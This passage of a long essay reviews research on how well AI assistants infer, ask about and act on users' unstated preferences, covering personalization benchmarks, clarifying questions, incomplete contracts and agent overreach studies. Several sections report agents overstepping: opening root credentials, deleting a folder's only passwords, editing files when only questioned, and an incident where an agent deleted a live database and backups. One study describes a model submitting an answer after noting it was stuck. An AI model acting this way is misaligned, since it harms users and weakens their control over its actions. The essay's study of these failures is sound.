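| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.44 |

Gemma-4-31B identified almost every unsuitable preference but still used them in its answers. The two largest models were better than the two smaller ones at judging which preferences were suitable, but their answers were no better. Giving a reasoning model more time to think also made almost no difference.

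Jang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity during writing, and it could still usually tell whether a preference applied. The instruction to write an answer seems to bias the models towards using whatever they know about the user. When Ministral-3-8B had to judge the preferences and then answer, the share of unsuitable preferences it rejected dropped from 84% to 19%. The researchers reduced the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score for applying a preference, and the model still applied most of the suitable ones.

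Such an error comes from a lack of capability, not a lack of evidence, and fixing it required nothing from the user. But the right decision is sometimes harder to infer. In another benchmark, where users revealed their preferences only through earlier conversation, the same four models rejected just 66% to 75% of the unsuitable preferences, even when judging them was the only task. Whether a preference applies may itself depend on another that the user has never expressed, such as whether she would like a joke in a letter to her landlord.

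### Do newer and larger models do better?

Newer models generally predict a person's preferences more accurately from the same records, but the gains are uneven. On PersonaMem-v2 with the longer history, accuracy rose from 38.2% for GPT-4.1 to 41.4% for GPT-5-Chat, and from 37.5% for GPT-4.1-mini to 44.1% for GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rises less reliably with model size. GPT-5-mini did far better than the smaller GPT-5-nano (33.9%), but it also beat GPT-5-Chat.

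A stronger model may have little to work with when the record covers only a few choices. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) gave models a few questions from each of 50 famous people, along with the answers each person was supposed to prefer, and asked for a description of the person. The paper then scored each description from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with an accurate profile. A model with seven billion parameters scored 0.23 against the right person's profile and 0.22 against a random person's, so it had learned almost nothing specific to that person. GPT-4 scored 0.29 and 0.26, a larger but still small difference. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers on the famous people's behalf, so the test provides little evidence about what those people really want.

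How far accuracy could rise depends on the test. In the simulation with consistent users, a model that made perfect use of a complete log could be right nearly every time, so GPT-5.2's 65% left a lot of room for improvement. For real people, the twins' 72% is about ten points below the participants' own consistency, and nobody knows how much of that gap any model could close using the answers it had. The participants' records are public, so researchers can test each new generation of models on the same people with the same evidence. Continued gains would show that earlier models had missed something. If accuracy stopped rising well below people's own consistency, the most likely explanation would be that the records lacked the information needed for better predictions, although a later model might still do better.

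## What do asking and showing add, and do better models need less of it?

When a person's records lack information an assistant needs, the assistant can ask her for it. But answering takes time, and most people will put up with only a few questions, so the assistant has to choose which ones to ask.

### When is a question worth asking?

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the person answers a question before the system acts. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

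V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, y is what the assistant produces, and U(y) is how much the user values it. The last term is the best expected outcome if the assistant doesn't ask. The term before it is the best expected outcome once the assistant has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give.

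Suppose a shop sells two laptops, and one buyer in ten minds fan noise. The fast laptop is noisy, so it is worth nothing to that buyer, who will return it, and 100 points to the others. The quiet laptop is slower and worth 85 points to everybody. Without asking, the assistant should recommend the fast laptop, for an average of 90 points. If it asks, it can recommend the quiet laptop to the buyers who mind noise and the fast one to the rest, for an average of 98.5. Asking adds 8.5 points on average, so if answering takes 2 points' worth of the buyer's time, the assistant should ask.

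Now suppose the laptop comes in grey or black, buyers are evenly split, and the wrong colour loses 1 point. A guess loses 0.5 points on average. Asking would save only that much, so the assistant should not ask. It is more uncertain about the colour (1 bit) than about the noise (0.47 bits), but the colour matters much less. Even the question about noise would be worthless if the shop sold a laptop that was both fast and quiet, because the assistant would recommend it to everybody.

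Better inference can reduce the number of questions an assistant needs to ask. Suppose a more capable assistant can tell from the same evidence that 80% of buyers each have only a 1% chance of minding the noise, while the rest each have a 46% chance. Asking improves the average outcome by 0.85 points in the larger group and 8.1 in the smaller one, so the assistant asks only the smaller group, which is one buyer in five instead of all of them. After deducting points for the questions, the average outcome across all buyers rises from 96.5 points to 97.4.

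However, the assistant has to estimate its own uncertainty correctly. If it wrongly estimated that only one buyer in a hundred minded the noise, it would value the question at 0.85 points and never ask. Buyers would then be 6.5 points worse off on average than with an assistant that always asked.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this reason for asking into a model of a person and a machine working together, now called an assistance game. Both act and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes her. It can score well only by giving her what she wants, so it gains by finding out what that is and needs no separate rule telling it to ask.

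In an assistance game, a system that watched someone make coffee every morning would learn to make coffee for her. If it instead adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose a diner wants her assistant to learn how much she would pay for quiet. If she weren't teaching, she would book a restaurant that is both cheap and quiet, which reveals nothing about the trade-off. If she instead picks an expensive quiet restaurant over a cheap noisy one, she pays more tonight, but the assistant can make better bookings later. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that systems did better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after ones that earned the most reward.

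The model assumes that the person knows her own reward function. It also needs an assumption about how her behaviour depends on that function, and the system cannot learn this relationship from behaviour alone.

### Telling and showing

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared describing a preference with revealing it through choices, in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a certain prize and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

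| What the predictor had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude, no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude, the person's choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Claude, the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude, instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude, the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices | 75% |

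Much of the accuracy again came from general knowledge. Claude was right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Showing Claude some of the person's choices added nine percentage points, and giving it written instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory.

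The instructions that Claude wrote help explain why telling did worse. Claude derived them entirely from a participant's 13 choices, so by the data-processing inequality they could not contain more information about her than the choices did. The participant could have written something more informative, because she also knew her own mind. Yet Claude's instructions worked better than the participants' own, which suggests that text can express these preferences but that people have trouble putting them into words. In Cao's model, this loss occurs at the articulation stage.

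Some of that loss may reflect limited effort rather than limited ability. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546. The advantage of choices over instructions was also smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI. Ellis and Huang found that human instructions resembling Claude's led to predictions closer to those based on choices, but resemblance to Claude's instructions explained only about 1% of the variation in that gap.

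Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so standard theory predicts the same preference in both cases. Among participants who showed no such reversals, instructions worked about as well as choices. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

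People were poor judges of which method worked better for them. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Among participants for whom one method was better, 56% picked it when they had to choose one for an agent to use, which was not significantly better than chance. Most picked the method they expected to work better, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong.

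The main results held when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but the models differed in two ways. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote from the participants' choices gave only 71% accuracy, no better than the participants' own instructions, while GPT-5.4 reached 74% with the instructions Claude had written. Models therefore vary in how well they describe someone's preferences. GPT-5.4 also followed a person's instructions less often when those instructions and the person's choices pointed to different lotteries, 49% of the time compared with 67% for Claude.

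A more capable model might not make much better predictions from the same 13 choices. Claude did about as well as an economic model with a simple account of risk, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. This does not prove that better predictions were impossible, because both could have missed the same patterns. The participants made their choices in response to questions the researchers had selected, rather than in ordinary life, so showing was a form of elicitation in this experiment.

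### Learning to ask better questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), an early attempt to have language models do the questioning. They had GPT-4 interview people about matters such as which articles they would like to read. The interviews often gave the model more information than prompts people wrote unaided, and participants said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. The models used are now several generations old, and they were prompted to ask questions rather than trained in how to ask them.

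Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask about details missing from a request. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model could question a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what was asked. It then wrote its own description of the image. Another model checked how many hidden details this description contained, and the share recovered was the reward in training.

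The researchers trained one version with simulated users who answered every question and another with users who might stop at any point. They then tested both on 78 new images.

| Assistant | Hidden details recovered without asking | Hidden details recovered with one question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

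Training hardly changed how well the model guessed, but it nearly tripled what the model learned from the same number of questions. The untrained model recovered only about 13 percentage points more by asking questions than by guessing, so letting a model ask questions helps little if it asks bad ones.

The trained assistants' questions were also longer, by 22 to 37 words on average, and drew longer answers, so part of the gain came from getting more out of the user with each question, not only from choosing better questions. When the assistants could decide when to stop, the trained ones still did much better than the untrained one, but their advantage was 6 to 17 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the exchange. The trained assistants also tended to stop too early, and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one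 question per hidden detail.

A study with 76 people tested whether the skill carried over to real users. Each person wrote prompts to recreate six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, and could stop answering the assistant's questions at any time. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, although they read and wrote more words. Their descriptions also improved more. On a scale where a description identical to the reference scores 1, the final description scored 0.035 higher than the participant's first prompt with the trained assistant, compared with 0.018 higher with the untrained one.

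These changes are small, the scale does not measure satisfaction, and nobody asked participants whether the missing details mattered to them. The photograph stood in for what they wanted and was in front of them throughout, so they always had a definite answer they could check. A person who is asked how much fan noise she can tolerate has nothing similar to look at. The comparison also involved only one small model, so it does not show how much training would add to a frontier model that may already ask better questions.

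### Do frontier agents ask or guess?

Benchmarks from 2026 test whether leading models ask when a task leaves something out. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted information such as the file to use or the threshold to apply, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. On tasks involving online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on all of the complete versions, 47% of the incomplete versions when it could not ask, and 78% when it could.

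Models differed in how often they asked. On the tool tasks, the rate ranged from 50% of attempts for Gemini 3 Flash to 97% for GPT-5.2. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Claude guessed better on the code tasks, succeeding 79% of the time without asking, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2. But the chance to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 91% and left Claude's unchanged, so GPT-5.2 ended up ahead.

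Agents also asked fewer questions when interrupting the user was more of a burden, which is consistent with the value-of-information formula. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. The chance to ask raised its average score by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second.

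How often a model asks depends heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts at simulated office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. When models did ask, their first question came on average 43% to 50% of the way through the work, when a wrong assumption could already have shaped much of it.

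In Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each task contains three to five gaps that an agent usually discovers only after starting work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database does not say how quick a stop has to be. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking. Their results for database queries, again counting the best of three attempts, were:

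| Model | Success with all the information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |

All four models could do the work once they had the information, and they had a tool for getting it. On software engineering tasks they did even worse, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models mostly failed to notice that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. These are failures of capability, because asking would have gotten the models the information they needed. The researchers chose tasks that required a question, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests require one.

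Agents are especially likely to overlook a missing restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks after removing the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent could do. Agents asked for clarification in 32% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 5% when the restrictions were missing. Without a goal, an agent can't finish, so it has a reason to stop and ask. Without the restrictions, agents finished as often as with full instructions, but none of the finished runs respected the restrictions the user had in mind.

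But agents could have respected some of the restrictions they broke without asking the user anything. In one task, an agent opened an account profile and a set of root credentials in all three runs where the request did not forbid it. Few users would want that, and a model with a better sense of what people usually want could have left the files alone. The laptop buyer's fan is a harder case, because the assistant can complete the purchase without seeing any sign that something is missing, and relying on what buyers generally want would lead it to the wrong machine.

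How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that supplies it with tools and context. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses. The same DeepSeek model asked in 47% of incomplete runs with one harness and 3% with another. None of these requests received a reply, so the results give only an estimate of how much an answer would have helped.

### Are newer models better at asking?

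Newer models appear to be better at noticing gaps, though no study has followed a long series of models under identical conditions. HiL-Bench scores asking with Ask-F1, which is high only when a model asks about most of the gaps and wastes few questions. In the April paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average across database queries and software engineering, at about 44%. Scale Labs' current leaderboard for the benchmark lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These could be Ask-F1 scores or success rates, but they are a large improvement either way, because success rates were lower than Ask-F1 scores in April. Differences in the tasks or settings could account for some of the improvement.

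General ability does not guarantee this improvement. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash when instructions were complete (84% against 82% success), but worse when they were incomplete (17% against 25%). Zhang and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that larger chat models asked more often than smaller ones.

Training a model directly to ask questions works better than waiting for the skill to appear. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks. By contrast, models given only instructions in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) either asked about every request or asked questions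 too vague to recover what was missing.

Asking more questions does not always help. In the formula, an answer can never make the expected outcome worse, leaving aside the burden of asking, because an ideal assistant would ignore useless answers. Real models are less able to ignore them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that extra questions could bring in irrelevant information that cancelled out the benefit of useful answers. It also points out that the user must be able to answer the question. Someone who reports that a program crashes may not know which function should handle the error.

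### How few answers could be enough?

Skill at asking counts against the strong claim. In the image experiment, the trained and untrained models could ask the same number of questions, but the trained one left 22% of the hidden details unrecovered and the untrained one left 72%. The trained model was no better at guessing, which suggests that the extra details all came from the user. This supports only the weak claim, because although communication was necessary, the model's capability determined how much it learned from the user.

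Trinh and colleagues endorse something close to the weak claim. They argue that however capable models become, some context will exist only in people's heads or an organisation's unwritten knowledge. Their benchmark cannot test this prediction, because they removed the needed information from everywhere an agent could look.

Information theory sets a minimum on how much a person must communicate. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying a preference exactly takes at least H(X|E) answers on average, where H(X|E) is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose a buyer has ten independent preferences, and the assistant knows that nine people in ten want the usual option for each. Asking about each preference separately takes ten answers. The total uncertainty is 4.7 bits, and the best set of questions would need fewer than 5.7 answers on average. But many of those questions would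 be about complicated combinations of preferences, and few people would want to answer them.

A draft can save effort more naturally. The assistant proposes the usual option for all ten preferences, and the buyer corrects whatever she dislikes. If each option is right 90% of the time, she corrects one item per draft on average. If a better model could use the same evidence to raise that accuracy to 99%, she would average one correction in every ten drafts. In this sense, better models need less from each person.

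Better models might also have reason to ask more questions. An assistant that can find only one suitable laptop gains nothing by asking the buyer about noise, because it would recommend the same laptop whatever she said. One that can search the whole market and compare fan designs can use her answer. So although a more capable assistant gains less from asking questions whose answers it can predict, it can also act on answers that a weaker one couldn't use.

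Drafts also leave some problems hidden, because a buyer can correct only what she notices. A picture of a laptop with its price and specifications doesn't let her hear the fan. Unless the assistant mentions the noise, she may approve the draft and discover the problem when she uses the laptop on the train.

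## Does the gap widen as systems take on larger tasks?

People give better systems bigger tasks. Someone who used to ask a model for a sorting function may now ask for a whole online shop in about as many words. That leaves the model far more to decide, as measured by Kaleta's ratio of scope to prompt length. It could guess each detail more accurately than an older model and still get more details wrong in total.

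Suppose the owner of a candle business asks an assistant for a product page and leaves ten choices open, such as whether the price goes above the scent. The assistant guesses each one right 95% of the time. A year later she asks a better assistant for the whole shop. Her request leaves 200 choices open, including whether customers need an account and who pays for returns, and the new assistant guesses each one right 99% of the time.

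If a system faces n open choices and guesses each one correctly with probability a, it will miss n(1 − a) of them on average. If the guesses are also independent, the chance of getting them all right is aⁿ.

| Task | Open choices | Accuracy on each | Expected misses | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page, older assistant | 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Whole shop, older assistant | 200 | 95% | 10 | almost zero |
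| Whole shop, better assistant | 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

The number of choices grew twentyfold while the error rate fell only to a fifth of its earlier value, so the owner gets four times as many misses. To keep misses at 0.5, the new assistant would need to be right 99.75% of the time. If each choice has two options and the assistants make the best possible guesses, the remaining uncertainty also grows, from about 3 bits for the page to about 16 for the shop.

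But this does not support the strong claim. When both assistants build the same shop, the better one makes two mistakes and the older one makes ten, though the better one learns nothing more from the owner. The gap widened because she delegated more. If she had instead ordered the shop from the older assistant as 20 small tasks, it would still have made ten mistakes in total, but she could have corrected each result before the next one built on it.

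Real guesses are rarely independent. An assistant that mistakes the owner for a wholesaler will get prices, delivery and accounts wrong together. The expected number of misses is still two, but they cluster, so the chance of a shop with no misses is above 13%. In the extreme case, all 200 guesses are right 99% of the time and all wrong 1% of the time.

### Do instructions grow with the task?

The argument assumes that people don't write much longer instructions for larger tasks. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants on long projects, makes the same assumption. Each session starts with a short request because users usually state a goal and then add requirements as they see drafts.

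*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions to a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. In 203 conversations, one of three junior researchers reworded a question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The first question omitted the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of the 176, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. These figures do not show how often first questions are incomplete, because Wen and colleagues selected conversations with a reworded question.

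A hard task can be fully specified in a short instruction. *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay written soon after the release of GPT-5, contrasts a mathematical olympiad problem with a slide deck for a company's board. The olympiad problem contains everything a solver needs in a few lines. The right slides depend on the company's strategy, what people said at the last meeting and which topics are taboo. The essay predicts that a model ten times smarter, with the same limited context, would make only slightly better slides.

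A reader objected that people also receive vague instructions, yet they work out what is missing and improve after feedback, so a model that can't do this still lacks intelligence. The objection is fair for details that a good colleague could infer from the same evidence. But the colleague may also have information the model lacks, such as what was said at the last meeting.

### Contracts that leave things out

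A longer instruction would leave fewer choices open, but nobody can write one that leaves none. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to AI. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Even a specific agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, is incomplete because it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

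People leave gaps in contracts partly because they cannot foresee everything, and because working out and writing down every case takes more effort than it is worth. They also leave out conditions that they cannot describe clearly or that a court could not check. Sometimes they postpone a decision because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that designers should therefore expect them.

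More precise languages do not remove the difficulty. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, points out that a programmer can prove that software meets a formal specification, but someone first has to write a complete and correct one. For a large, messy application, writing the specification is often harder than writing the application.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would be ashamed to break it.

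Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need access to the same outside norms. They think the right action varies too much for designers to write these norms into a system. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, but it may not be if those patients consider the vase sacred.

Language models have since learned many customs from text, which weakens the comparison with the box-carrying robot. An assistant building the candle shop does not need the owner to tell it to keep customers' card numbers secret. But law and custom reflect what people can reasonably expect of one another, so they mainly help with common preferences. The assistant could not infer from them that the owner privately hates pop-up windows.

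### When omitted things share resources

A gap can do more harm when the system is very good at pursuing what the instruction mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economic argument that schools may do better paying teachers a fixed salary than paying them by test scores. Teachers paid by scores have a reason to spend less time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

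Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. All of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The system's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Each attribute k also has a floor, b_k, below which it cannot fall. The first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state s*, then

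s*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k

A state cannot be final if an omitted attribute is still above its floor, because the system could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective covers only revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system gradually shifts resources towards its objective:

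| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | The system's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, then makes things worse than they were at the start. A weaker optimiser that stopped midway would have served the designers better. The gap between what the designers want and what they told the system to do is the same throughout, but the harm it causes depends on how far the system optimises.

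The loss here is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every level of value u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This condition fails for someone who would accept any loss of diversity in return for enough revenue. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The final value can then fall below any level, regardless of which attributes the objective includes or which algorithm the system uses.

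Besides omissions, optimisation can magnify the mistake of rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system must then wait 1,000 steps before trying again. If the objective gives 5 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, the system earns far more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

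Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits, which is difficult when nobody can list those things. The other is for the person to check the results at regular intervals and give the system a new objective, made up of the things that extra resources would improve most at that point. At the start of the example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue as on diversity, so the original objective is a good one. By the midway point, spending on either adds the same value, and the designers need to stop the system or change its objective.

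Regular updating guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps its objective. If the system is not efficient, the person's best protection against the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

The theorem supports the claim that people have to keep communicating, but it assumes part of what needs to be proved. The system in the model gives no weight to anything the person left out and never infers that she might value it. An assistant with a good prior would give weight to many unmentioned things, so the theorem applies only to things the assistant has missed entirely.

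### Measuring how agents fill the gaps

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his colleagues propose a measure of how far an AI agent's actions depart from what the user meant. They would judge the agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, and would test the model together with its harness, the software that runs it as an agent.

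The measure would cover two kinds of failure, which can occur in the same task. In a "Dionysus" failure, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, the system takes a request literally and does the wrong thing, such as buying a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee. In a "golem" failure, the system does the right thing in a harmful way, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight.

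Schneier and his colleagues suggest testing agents in a safe copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. The score would reflect each agent's worst behaviour and weight failures by the harm they would cause. It would also have to reflect whether the agent does the job, because otherwise an agent could earn a perfect score by stalling, refusing or asking the user too many questions.

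The reasonable-person standard limits what the measure can detect. A reasonable person might well have recommended the laptop with the noisy fan, so an agent could score perfectly and still miss every private preference.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents fail in two similar ways, by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. The agents received 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, each worded in 32 ways that ranged from explicit to vague. Depending on the model and harness, agents made at least one of these mistakes in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted at all.

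Agents' accuracy fell most when the request was vague about its target. Of the runs in which agents acted, 68% were fully correct when the request named the exact target, but only 9% were when it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". The models were small or a generation old, but a better model may also be unable to tell which candidate the user means if nothing else distinguishes them. It could still notice the ambiguity and ask. Agents also paid little attention to the stakes, acting about as often when a mistake could spread to shared or live systems as when it could not.

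Stating the limits of a task makes an agent much less likely to overstep. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the prompt left this out, and never when the prompt included it. In one task, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of some passwords. The harness also made a difference, with the same Claude model overstepping in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another.

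Agents also miss evidence that is available to them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

Newer models still do things that nobody asked for, though seldom anything serious. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. One model, when asked how feasible a change was, made the change. Some of the edits affected only comments or documentation. Across all the scenarios, the models' average scores for overreach were between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning).

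None of these results shows that the gap widens with the size of the task. A direct test would be to give one model larger and larger tasks with equally short instructions, and count the choices users wanted to reverse.

Records of real use are more encouraging. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes. An underspecified request contributed to 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, which counts against a widening gap if developers were handing over larger tasks in the same period. However, the records include only mistakes that developers noticed and mentioned.

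### How many of the open choices matter?

The arithmetic assumes the owner cares about every open choice, but she will accept any reasonable option for most of them. If she cares about only 20 of the 200, and the assistant has a 99% chance of getting each one right, she can expect 0.2 mistakes that matter to her, and the chance of no such mistakes rises from 13% to 82%.

The same is true of some oversteps that researchers count. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents left behind unrequested test and drafting scripts in up to 79% of runs on one type of task. Many users would hardly mind an extra file.

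However, an assistant may be less accurate on the choices that matter. People often care most about the details where their preferences differ, and these are the hardest to guess. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of getting each of the 20 choices the owner cares about right, and any option will do for the other 180. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but she can now expect two mistakes that matter to her, and the chance that it makes none falls to 12%.

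Programmers have also long accepted choices they never examined. *The Specification Spectrum* observes that a programmer who adds a library to a project rarely reads its thousands of lines. She relies on a short description and many unwritten assumptions, which an update can break within days. If software built this way is good enough, a shop built by an assistant that made many unexamined choices may be too.

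The comparison is only partly reassuring. Thousands of people may use the same library, so bad defaults tend to attract complaints, and a programmer can look up what the library does. But an assistant may make a new combination of choices for one customer, which no other user will have tested. Accepting a default also does not show that someone likes it, as with the laptop buyer who accepted the fan until she heard it.

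Another reply is that the owner can treat the finished shop as a draft and have the two mistakes corrected. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes in their records took developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. This reply is consistent with the weak claim, because a correction is direct communication. It also explains why a larger gap at the start of a task need not lead to a worse result.

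Corrections work less well when mistakes are hard to see. Wen and colleagues removed details such as the scope from complete research questions and gave both versions to deep research agents. Reports based on the incomplete questions met the original need less well, but where the researchers checked citations, the sources supported the claims about as reliably as they did for the complete questions. A reader who judged a report by its sources would not have noticed that it answered a different question. Larger pieces of work also take longer to inspect.

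When an agent acts directly on something important, the user has no draft to check first. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a test system. Its instructions didn't restrict it to that system, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

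## What if the preference is not yet formed?

Someone who corrects a draft may be working out what she wants as she looks at it, rather than comparing it with a result she already had in mind. The laptop buyer was still working out whether a larger screen was worth the extra weight. Psychologists have evidence that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that what they come to prefer depends on how they are asked. Most arguments for the claim assume instead that the preference already exists and is only hidden from the system.

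### Two ways to ask about the same bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets such as these:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

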